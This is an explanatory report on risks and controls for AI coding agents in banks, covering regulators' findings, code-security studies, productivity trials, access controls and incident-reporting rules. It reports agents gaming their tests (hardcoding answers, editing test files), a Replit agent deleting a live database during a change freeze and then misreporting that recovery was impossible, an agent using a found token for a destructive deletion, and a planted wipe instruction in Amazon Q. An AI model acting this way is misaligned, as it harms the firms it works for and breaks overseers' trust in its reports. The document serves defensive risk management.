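| Boards | Strong interest in AI's benefits, but limited technical knowledge and too much reliance on vendors' presentations | Enough understanding to challenge management; an AI strategy within the firm's risk limits, with clear triggers for action |
| Security and software | Strained change controls; access systems not yet adapted to agents; gaps in security testing; slow fixes; staff using unapproved tools | Security testing of AI-generated code and software libraries; controls on privileged access and agents; prompt fixes; fallback processes for critical operations |
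| Governance | A tendency to treat AI as "just another technology"; weak monitoring, change management and retirement of AI tools | An inventory of tools and uses; clear ownership throughout a tool's life; staff training; human involvement in high-risk decisions |
| Suppliers | Heavy dependence on one provider at some firms; few tested exit plans; contracts with few specific terms on audits, model updates or incidents | A map of the full AI supply chain; enough transparency to understand model behaviour and material changes; credible exit arrangements |
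| Assurance | Fragmented, occasional checks; many audit and risk teams without the skills to assess agents or AI-assisted coding | Checks that work together across types of risk; continuous monitoring in proportion to importance; teams able to assess AI independently |

APRA also found that AI was helping firms discover security flaws faster than they could fix them. Every fix is also a change, so the same reviewers face more new code and more urgent repairs at once. Slowing every change would relieve the reviewers but leave known flaws open to attackers for longer.

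The letter sets no minimum review time and does not rule out AI reviewers. APRA says its existing standards already require firms to manage AI risk, and it threatens stronger supervisory action, including enforcement where appropriate, against those that don't. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reports that APRA has since added reviews of AI governance to its corporate plan.

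### The outages at Amazon

The dispute over outages at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell a failure of AI from a failure of change control. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AI agents had caused outages at Amazon's cloud business. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to The Stack.

Amazon replied that there had been only one such disruption, in December 2025, and that it affected a single service in one of 39 regions. It attributed the disruption to "user error", saying that someone had set access permissions incorrectly and that this could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. GeekWire also reported that Amazon did not consider the AI tool at fault. Amazon still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Both accounts could be true, since excessive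 permissions are more dangerous when an agent can act on them without anyone watching.

In March, four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported plan to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

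Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

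NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a broader measure. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems had to get two people to review each change and use a formal documentation and approval tool. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to all changes, with or without AI. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant was partly responsible for about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March, and a change released without the formal approval process caused 6.3 million lost orders on 5 March.

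If those figures are right, skipping the process did far more damage than the AI tool did. The wiki incident also shows a weakness in giving extra scrutiny only to AI-written code. The engineer acted on AI advice, so labeling AI-written code would not have revealed the AI's involvement. A bank would do better to base its controls on what a change could damage, as Amazon's reported reset did.

### Making review manageable

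Ranking changes by risk lets a bank use its reviewers' time better. If 5% of the 18,000 weekly changes affect critical systems, the bank could triple the review time for each of those 900 changes to an hour by taking about two minutes from each of the others, which would still get almost 18 minutes.

The agent should not assign the ranks. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a review process run partly by AI, warns that an AI tool might classify a disruptive change as safe. A bank can instead use fixed rules, such as giving a high rank to any change that affects interest, payments or access permissions. The rules also have to cover shared code, because a small, harmless-looking edit to a shared date function could change the number of days for which every saver earns interest.

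Smaller changes are easier to understand and to reverse. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests for files that set up servers and networks. The median human-written request covered 71 lines, compared with 247 for agent-written requests that disclosed the agent's involvement and 302 for those that did not. A reviewer with 20 minutes would have to read about 15 lines a minute to finish 302 lines, but fewer than four a minute to finish 71. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether agents' changes are larger in general, so a bank should check its own. Telling the agent to leave unrelated code alone is better than splitting a 300-line change into four pieces, which leaves just as much to read and can hide how the pieces work together.

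Automated tests can handle more changes without taking more of the reviewers' time. In the illustrative week, if reviewers still caught only half the faults they saw, new tests would have to stop 420 of the 900 faulty changes before review to bring escapes back to 240. That is a lot to expect of general tests, but a bank can test some critical programs very thoroughly. For the rounding change, it could run the old and new programs on an anonymised copy of every savings account and investigate any difference that the ticket does not explain. It could then release the new program to 1% of savers. If an undetected fault took $3 from each of them, the total loss would be $60,000 instead of $6 million.

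Senior engineers may spot problems that are missing from both the ticket and the tests, such as an old mortgage product that depends on the savings program. But their time is scarce. At 15 minutes per change, reviewing the 900 critical changes takes 225 hours a week, or just over two hours for each of 100 senior engineers. Reviewing all 18,000 changes would take each engineer 45 hours a week, so in practice they would approve most of them unread.

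## How good and how secure AI-written code is

How much review and testing a bank needs depends on how often its coding agent writes faulty code and how often its reviewers notice the faults. Researchers have measured these faults many times, but mostly in open-source projects, seldom inside banks, and often with models that vendors have since replaced. They also know much more about what agents write than about what human reviewers catch.

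### How often the code is insecure

Estimates of how much AI-written code contains security weaknesses range from about one in eight to well over half, largely because researchers count different things. One of the lower estimates comes from Schreiber and Tippe, who scanned 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories. Python had the highest rate, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). Scanners miss many flaws, but many files also do nothing risky, such as those that only format dates.

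Veracode, which sells security testing, tests models on tasks that involve a security risk, so its failure rates are much higher. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the average pass rate was 56% across more than 100 models and had barely moved over four rounds of testing. That average includes old models, which could hide rapid improvement in new ones, but in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), six of 11 new models passed only 50% to 53% of 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. The report predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

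Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, removed 186 whole features from open-source Python projects and asked agents to write them again from descriptions that did not mention security. They then tested whether each feature worked and was secure. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the features, but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

Endor Labs, another security company, has run an extended version of the test on Claude 4 Sonnet's successors. In March 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for 84.4% of tasks and secure code for 7.8%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% and 37.4%, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). About 43% of Fable 5.1's working solutions were therefore secure, compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original test. That is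 real progress, but if a bank had accepted every working solution from Fable 5.1, more than half of them would still have been insecure.

Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had originally written insecurely, so those programmers' original code would have scored zero. These figures therefore do not show that agents write less secure code than people, and the agents' failure rate on ordinary changes is probably much lower.

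### Old code as a template

A coding agent reads the surrounding code before it writes, and banks have a lot of old code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the surrounding code is insecure. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once left a memory-safety flaw, such as failing to check that data fits the space reserved for it. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again. They tested this in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the safety check and one where it did not.

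All five models wrote less secure code in the insecure version, with the share of secure results falling by 25 to 49 percentage points, and by 35 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents to match the project's style widened the gap to 39 to 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, still left a gap of 11 to 32 points.

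Twenty pairs of tasks from five projects is a small sample, and a result only had to compile and withstand one known attack to count as a success. The effect was also much weaker when the agents did not need the surrounding code. In a separate test with 96 web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the score by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, already have successors. But these two followed insecure examples as their predecessors had, so another update probably won't end the problem. The invented bank would do well to fix a known flaw everywhere it occurs in the payments code before letting an agent add to that code.

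The bank could also put security requirements in every request. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once with and once without a paragraph of security requirements on topics such as password storage. The paragraph cut scanner findings per application by about a third with both tools. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications used, which brought in more packages with serious known flaws. Andročec did not check whether an attacker could exploit the reported flaws. Newer models have since replaced the two tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

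An approved list of packages may help as much as a well-written request. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran 33 attacks on web applications built by the two tools, and attributed most of the pattern in the scores to the ready-made frameworks the applications were built on. They ran only 12 sessions, so this is weak evidence.

Model companies can also train agents to write safer code. Zhao and colleagues found that hints about likely flaws improved security but lowered the share of working solutions by seven percentage points. *SecureVibe* (2026) avoided that trade-off by training an agent to plan and test for security risks that the request did not mention. The training raised the share of secure solutions on Zhao and colleagues' test by 11.5 percentage points and the share of working ones by 13.6.

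### Whether reviewers notice

There is less evidence on human reviewers. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers trust AI-written code too much, skip careful review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. The security tests above did not measure what share of flaws reviewers catch, which a bank would also need to know.

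Careful review is also expensive. Haynes estimated that reviewing Fable 5.1's work would cost about $7,800, because nobody could tell which changes were secure without reading them all. If the run covered about 200 tasks, like Endor Labs' version of the test in March, that is roughly $100 of review for each secure change, compared with about $10 to generate it. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in making manual review look costly. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that reviewers recognise a secure change when they read one, which may be optimistic.

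Agents can find many of their own flaws when asked. Sun and colleagues took code in which an agent had reproduced a known flaw and asked the same agent whether the code contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw 64% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. When nobody asked, they warned of it in at most 12% of cases, and three of the five models never did. A bank could therefore ask the agent to review its own code as a separate step. It would still need to measure false alarms, because Sun and colleagues asked only about flawed code.

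### Whether developers become faster

The best-known trial inside a bank was a six-week experiment with about 100 people at ANZ in Australia. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports that participants with GitHub Copilot completed algorithmic exercises in Python 42.3% faster on average. People who were less proficient in Python gained most. Chatterjee and colleagues reported the trial in 2024, before Copilot had an agent that could take on a whole task. The exercises were short and did not cover most of the work involved in changing a 20-year-old ledger. Banks do not appear to have published a comparable trial since.

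A larger set of trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain at 26%, with most of it going to junior developers and little or none to senior developers who knew their code well. Field experiments like these typically count completed tasks or added lines of code, which developers can raise by splitting up their work or writing longer code.

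In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measured how long 16 developers took to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed. A bank that relies on its developers' impressions could also overestimate how much time AI saves.

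Newer tools have probably reversed that result, although by how much is unclear. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had been in the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no effect.

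METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains.

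Even a 4% time saving would just cover the extra review in the earlier example. A developer who codes for 20 hours a week would save 48 minutes, and the extra review takes 45. An 18% saving would be about three and a half hours a week.

### Whether faults and outages rise

In Google's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers, greater use of AI was associated with faster software delivery but less stable releases. The survey does not show that AI caused the instability, because respondents reported both their own AI use and their results, and struggling teams may turn to AI more. APRA's finding about strained release controls is consistent with the link between AI use and less stable releases.

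Agents may also leave code that gets harder to change over time. Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI training data, runs a test with 36 problems and 196 checkpoints to see how code quality declines. On its highest listed effort setting, GPT-6 Astra solved about 16% of the checkpoints by the strictest of three standards and 69% by the loosest. The test covers recent models but does not measure outages, and it would be more useful to a bank if human developers had taken it too.

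### Agents that cheat on their tests

An agent can pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied two forms of it: writing the expected answers into the program and editing the test files. Suppose the savings team tests its rounding rule on three balances. An agent could write a program that returns the right interest for those three balances and the wrong interest for other balances. If passing the tests is enough to release a change, the faulty program would go live.

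Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported more of the scores:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
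| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large differences, which occur within one company's products as well as between companies. A developer who switched from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash would be using a model that cheated almost eight times as often. The four open-weight models, which a bank could run on its own computers to keep its code private, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

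At 4,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 32 cheated tasks a day, and a rate of 50.9% would mean more than 2,000. The invented bank's numbers could be lower, because its tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, which tests of its own code would not have caught.

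Telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that cheated even though their reasoning mentioned the instruction not to. Changing the agent's surroundings appears to work better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that scored the work. Its summary reports that simple hardening of the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making the agents less successful. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones, so a bank should not assume that an agent that handles website text honestly will do the same with a difficult payments fault.

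Cheating is easier to detect when the bank keeps the agent's reasoning. In 72% of the cheating episodes that Thaman studied, the agent had written out a rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate. Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Hidden tests are still useful for catching ordinary coding errors. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, but treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

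### AI as a finder of flaws

A bank that refused AI tools because of these results would keep the flaws it already has. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Ong and Vikati note that the model found previously unknown flaws in decades-old code, and much of the software banks run is also decades old. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation strengthens the case for using AI defensively, because attackers with similar tools would need less skill to turn a flaw into a theft.

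The bank can use an AI agent to find flaws without letting it write code. An agent that searches the payments code for missing checks only needs permission to read it, and a developer can write the repairs, so the danger of a bad AI-written change is a poor reason to forgo the search. The bank would still be sending its code to the vendor, and it might find flaws faster than it could fix them, as the firms that APRA examined did.

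An AI-written repair needs the same review as any other change, but each repair removes flawed code that an agent might otherwise copy. If the flaw is serious and the repair is three lines long, using a reviewed AI repair today is probably safer than waiting until next month for a human to write one.

### What a bank can infer about its own code

The broad patterns in these studies probably hold inside a bank, but the percentages are much less likely to. Researchers ran most of the security tests on open-source code in languages such as Python and C, while many banks' core systems run on COBOL. Security tests also would not detect a secure program that calculates interest incorrectly.

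A bank could try to fill the gap with METR's method. It would list the tasks first, decide at random which ones the agent may do, and count the faults that emerge over the following months. Comparing the faults in agents' and developers' past changes could mislead, because developers may have given agents the easier tasks. The bank should also record the tasks that developers drop, since METR found that some developers never finished the work they had to do without AI.

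Suppose 2% of human changes cause a fault and the bank wants an 80% chance of noticing if the agent's rate is 4%. The number of changes it needs in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

Here, 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. A bank with 12,000 changes a week could make the 2,280 changes in a day or so, though it would have to wait for the faults to surface. A small bank with 20 changes a week would need more than two years, and its vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Small banks that use the same agent could get an answer sooner by pooling their results.

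## Limiting, watching and stopping an agent

Testing and review check the code an agent submits, but they do little about the commands it runs, the files it opens and the systems it connects to while writing that code.

A bank can learn more about controlling a coding agent from how it treats contractors than from how it treats software. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so the bank can test it and know roughly what to expect. Like a contractor, a coding agent receives a task in ordinary words, chooses its own steps and needs a login. Banks limit a contractor's access rather than try to predict everything the contractor will do. They issue a badge in the contractor's own name that opens only some doors and expires on a set date, and they can cancel it at any time.

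The comparison between agents and contractors has limits. An agent has nothing to lose, unlike a contractor, who may lose the job or face a lawsuit for damaging the bank's systems. Agents also work much faster, and a bank may run thousands at once. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab adds that people know why they are running a command, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. An agent also tends to keep going after a mistake, when people who realise they have made one tend to stop and ask for help. These are impressions rather than measurements, and Abdelwahab works for Railway, a hosting company whose systems had just accepted an agent's request to delete a customer's database.

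### Three incidents in coding tools

That customer was PocketOS, which runs a software platform for rental businesses. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was working on something unrelated when it found a token on the user's machine (a string of characters that works as a password for programs). It used the token, which gave access to everything in the account, to send Railway a deletion request. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but requests sent directly by a program took effect at once.

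The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD entry also lists significant data loss and the deletion of all backups. Railway later recovered the database, however, and Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only looked unavailable on the customer's screen. A token limited to the agent's task would have prevented the deletion. Being able to undo it would have made the outage much shorter, and Railway has since extended its 48-hour undo window to direct requests (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

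In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, which sells an AI coding platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent then wrongly reported that it could not restore the data, which Lemkin recovered by hand. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which would have kept the agent away from the data regardless of how it interpreted its instructions.

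The third incident, also in July 2025, was an attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS had given the assistant's automated build system a token with too much access. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the assistant's public repository, and the code went into a release automatically, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes an instruction in the code for the AI to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running. A token with narrower access would have kept the attacker out, and a human check before release might have caught the code.

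None of these incidents happened at a bank, and a large bank probably already keeps most developers out of its live databases. However, APRA found that some large Australian financial firms had not yet adapted their access systems to agents.

### Whose login the agent uses

The other controls work much better if the agent has a non-human identity. With a separate account, the bank can give the agent less access than the developer who uses it and tell the two apart in its records. It can also block the agent without locking out the developer.

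This fails when an agent runs on a developer's computer under the developer's own login. If a developer on the savings team can open customer records to investigate complaints, so can the agent. OSFI lists shared and inherited credentials among the key risks because they make it hard to tell who did what. Amazon's cloud outage in December 2025 involved this kind of inherited access. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer using its Kiro agent had "broader permissions than expected", and the resulting outage reportedly lasted 13 hours.

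One account shared by every agent would be only slightly better. If the invented bank ran all 4,000 daily tasks under that account, its security staff could see that an agent had opened a payments file, but not for which task. The bank could instead create an identity for each task, link it to the developer who started the task, and delete it when the task ends. It would have to automate this and check for identities that the automation had failed to delete. OSFI recommends periodic recertification, in which someone confirms that each account still needs its access.

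The bank then applies least privilege, giving the account only the access its task requires. To correct the rounding rule, the savings agent has to read the interest program, write to one branch and run tests on made-up accounts. It doesn't need the payments code or the live database. If the bank withholds access to both, it doesn't have to foresee every mistake the agent might make with them.

People often grant more access than a task needs because it is easier. Railway offers four levels of access, and PocketOS's token had the broadest. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Permission to delete files in one folder can also affect files elsewhere. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes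 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make one Windows folder appear inside another. A bank that lets an agent delete files in one folder should check where the links in that folder lead.

Permissions that seem safe on their own can also be dangerous together. OSFI warns of tool chaining, in which an agent uses several tools in sequence. If one tool lets the agent read customer records and another lets it post to a website, the agent can publish the records. The bank would miss this risk if it approved each tool separately.

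Credentials that expire quickly are useful for less time if they are stolen or forgotten. PocketOS's agent found a token that was still valid because nobody had set it to expire soon. OSFI recommends just-in-time access, which means the bank grants a permission when the task needs it and lets it lapse soon afterwards. An agent could still misuse its access during the task. With an hour-long credential, it could make 400 deletions at nine seconds each. Just-in-time access also leaves older tokens in place, so the bank should search developers' machines for them and cancel any it finds before it lets agents run there.

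### Approved tools and hidden instructions

A bank can keep one allow-list of the agents developers may install and another of the tools those agents may use. OSFI suggests enforcing the second list with a gateway, a checkpoint that requests to other systems must pass through. For the savings agent, the gateway could allow requests for results from the test system and block all others.

A gateway works only if the agent can't go around it. Railway already offered AI tools a connection with a fixed set of actions and no tokens stored on the user's disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". But PocketOS's agent instead used a general-purpose command to send its request straight to Railway. A bank that lets an agent run any command on a developer's machine has allowed far more than what is on its list.

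An approved tool can also become dangerous through an update, as Amazon Q did. The malicious version came out on 17 July 2025, and outside researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). A bank that waited a week before installing updates would have avoided it. Otherwise, the bank would have had to find every installed copy, because withdrawing the version did not remove it from machines that already had it. AWS published the version's digital fingerprint to help identify those copies.

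Delaying updates can leave security flaws unfixed for longer. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that opening a malicious project with Amazon Q's editor plug-ins could automatically run commands if the developer had marked the project as trusted. SC Media reports that an attacker could have obtained the developer's active cloud credentials this way, and that AWS released the fix on 12 May. The bulletin followed six weeks later, so a bank could not have relied on it to identify the May update as urgent. Still, a week's delay would have left the flaw open only until 19 May, which seems acceptable in return for some protection against a compromised release.

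Prompt injection is harder to block with a list because the agent may be using an approved tool for an approved task. A coding agent reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code, any of which can contain text planted by an attacker. The model receives both this material and the developer's request as text, and it cannot reliably tell which to obey. It might therefore follow a planted instruction to send files to a stranger, which a human contractor would probably report.

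AWS acknowledged such weaknesses in two of its coding tools in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). If a developer had a chat session open and the agent accessed a malicious file, some commands could run without a person confirming them. Vendors can fix particular weaknesses and train models to resist attacks, but a bank would be wise to assume that some will succeed and to limit what a misled agent could do. An agent that reads bug reports from the public should have no access to secrets and no way to send data to unfamiliar addresses. OSFI also advises banks to include prompt injection when they test their defences against simulated attacks.

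### Approvals, logs and the off switch

Requiring human approval for high-impact actions protects against mistakes that the agent's permissions would allow, but only if the agent cannot skip the approval. Lemkin instructed the agent to get approval, and it ignored him. If the database had blocked every deletion until a second person confirmed it, the agent could not have deleted anything without that confirmation.

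Asking developers to approve too many commands makes their approval meaningless. Suppose each of the invented bank's 4,000 daily tasks involves 30 commands. Approving every command, at ten seconds each, would take developers 333 hours a day, and they would soon start clicking "yes" without reading. If the bank required approval for only 1% of the commands, developers could spend a full minute on each and need just 20 hours a day. The bank could choose that 1% by looking for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting live data or changing who has access to it.

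The approver also has to understand the request. PocketOS's agent used a string of letters and numbers to identify the storage it was going to delete. A person who saw only that string might well have approved the request, so the approval screen should state that the storage holds live customer data.

Making an action reversible can be better than asking for approval. With Railway's 48-hour window, a customer can recover from a bad deletion whether a person approved it or nobody saw it. A bank can do the same for files, servers and database records, but it can't reliably take back a payment or customer data once it has left the bank's systems, so sending either one needs approval in advance.

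Logs let the bank reconstruct what happened. They should record the agent's commands, the files it opened, the requests that the bank's systems refused, and the person who assigned the task. The bank should store the logs where the agent can't change or delete them. Claude Code's session transcripts, for example, are on the developer's disk, where an agent with permission to delete files could remove them.

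An investigator should start with the database's own records, because an agent's explanation of its behaviour is unreliable. Replit's agent described itself as "panicking", and many news reports repeated the word, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its motives without any record of what caused its behaviour. The agent also claimed, falsely, that Lemkin could not restore the data.

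Nobody can read every log. OSFI recommends sending data on AI activity to the bank's existing security monitoring, so that software can look for anomalies and block access or isolate a system automatically. This monitoring works best when the agent has a narrow job. The software can easily flag a sudden request for payments passwords from an agent that has only ever opened the savings code, but almost nothing looks unusual when an agent works on 40 programs a day.

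An off switch limits the damage once somebody notices a problem. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because commands it has already started can keep running, and so can a copy in the vendor's cloud. The bank should be able to cancel the agent's credentials and block its network connections without waiting for the vendor. If the agent uses a developer's login, the bank also has to lock out that developer, who may understand the problem best.

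The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to stop it. The off switch is more useful against slower failures, such as an agent that spends an afternoon changing access settings. Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause problems. If it has applied the new rounding rule to half the savings accounts, the bank has to know which half before it reopens the system. The bank should therefore practise stopping agents mid-task and decide in advance who may do so at night.

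### OSFI's July 2026 bulletin

On 13 July 2026, OSFI published the bulletin that recommends many of these controls, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*. OSFI had warned in an April bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that models such as Claude Mythos Preview leave banks much less time to respond to attacks. The July bulletin covers the AI that banks use themselves. OSFI links each group of measures to its existing guidelines: B-13 on technology and cyber risk, E-21 on operational resilience, and B-10 on third parties.

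| Subject | Measures OSFI suggests | Existing guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Better understanding of AI among senior managers; a named owner throughout an AI system's life; limits on autonomy; clear triggers for stepping in | B-13, principles 1 to 3 |
| Data and decisions | Trusted data sources; no sensitive data in unapproved tools; human accountability for important decisions; monitoring of prompts and outputs | B-13, principles 3 to 5, 14 and 15 |
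| Software changes | Security checks on AI-written code before release; change controls on models, data, tools and agents; tests under normal and stressed conditions | B-13, principles 6 to 9 |
| Agents' access | Separate identities; narrow and short-lived access; allow-lists; approvals; reviewed logs | B-13, principles 5, 8 and 14 to 16 |
| Cyber security | Tests for misuse; faster repair of flaws with AI's help; automatic blocking; rehearsed plans for AI incidents | B-13, principles 14 to 17 |
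| Resilience and suppliers | Maps of AI dependencies; tests of AI outages; manual fallbacks; a duty on vendors to disclose their use of AI | E-21; B-13, principles 11 to 13; B-10, outcomes 2 to 4 |

OSFI presents the measures as sound practices that institutions "can consider", so a bank could leave one out without breaching the bulletin. Ignoring the risk altogether would be harder to defend, because OSFI considers the measures consistent with expectations that already apply. For example, an examiner could ask a bank that lets agents use developers' logins how it meets the B-13 principles on access.

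Because the bulletin links to older guidelines, banks also don't need a separate AI rulebook. A bank's access team can extend its current procedures to agents, and its resilience team can add an AI outage to the failures it already rehearses. But the bulletin lacks detail. OSFI does not define a high-impact action or specify how long a short-lived credential should last. It suggests automatic blocking and incident plans but does not list an off switch as a separate control, so a bank could follow the bulletin fairly closely and still have no tested way to stop all its agents at once.

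The duty on vendors is also narrow. OSFI suggests that banks require third parties to disclose whether and how they use AI to deliver services. A vendor could meet that requirement by telling the invented bank once that its product is an AI agent, and the bank would still need a contract clause on harmful actions.

### When a bank has to report an incident

American banks must tell their main federal supervisor about certain incidents within 36 hours. This rule has applied since May 2022 and is set out in OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). It covers incidents that cause actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, and that have materially disrupted the bank or are reasonably likely to do so. Material disruption includes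 an inability to serve a material portion of customers, the failure of a business line that would cause a material loss, and a threat to the country's financial stability.

Two commenters asked the agencies to exclude incidents without a malicious or security-related cause, but the agencies confirmed that the definition covers incidents "from whatever cause". An incident caused by an agent's mistake can therefore count. If an agent took a bank's deposit system offline for 30 hours, as happened to PocketOS's platform, the bank would almost certainly have to report the outage, though it might restore service before the reporting deadline.

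The 36 hours begin when the bank determines that the incident meets the tests, not when the incident happens. DORA is stricter because one of its deadlines runs from when the bank becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 5 of a European Commission regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025), a bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. Some smaller financial firms get extra time for the first two reports at weekends, but banks do not.

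Suppose an agent at the invented bank deletes the live savings database. Staff notice at 7 a.m. on Tuesday and classify the incident as major at 10 a.m. Under DORA, the first report is due by 2 p.m. that day. If the bank sends it at 2 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 2 p.m. on Friday. If the bank also determines at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that the incident meets the American tests, it must notify its US supervisor by 10 p.m. on Wednesday.

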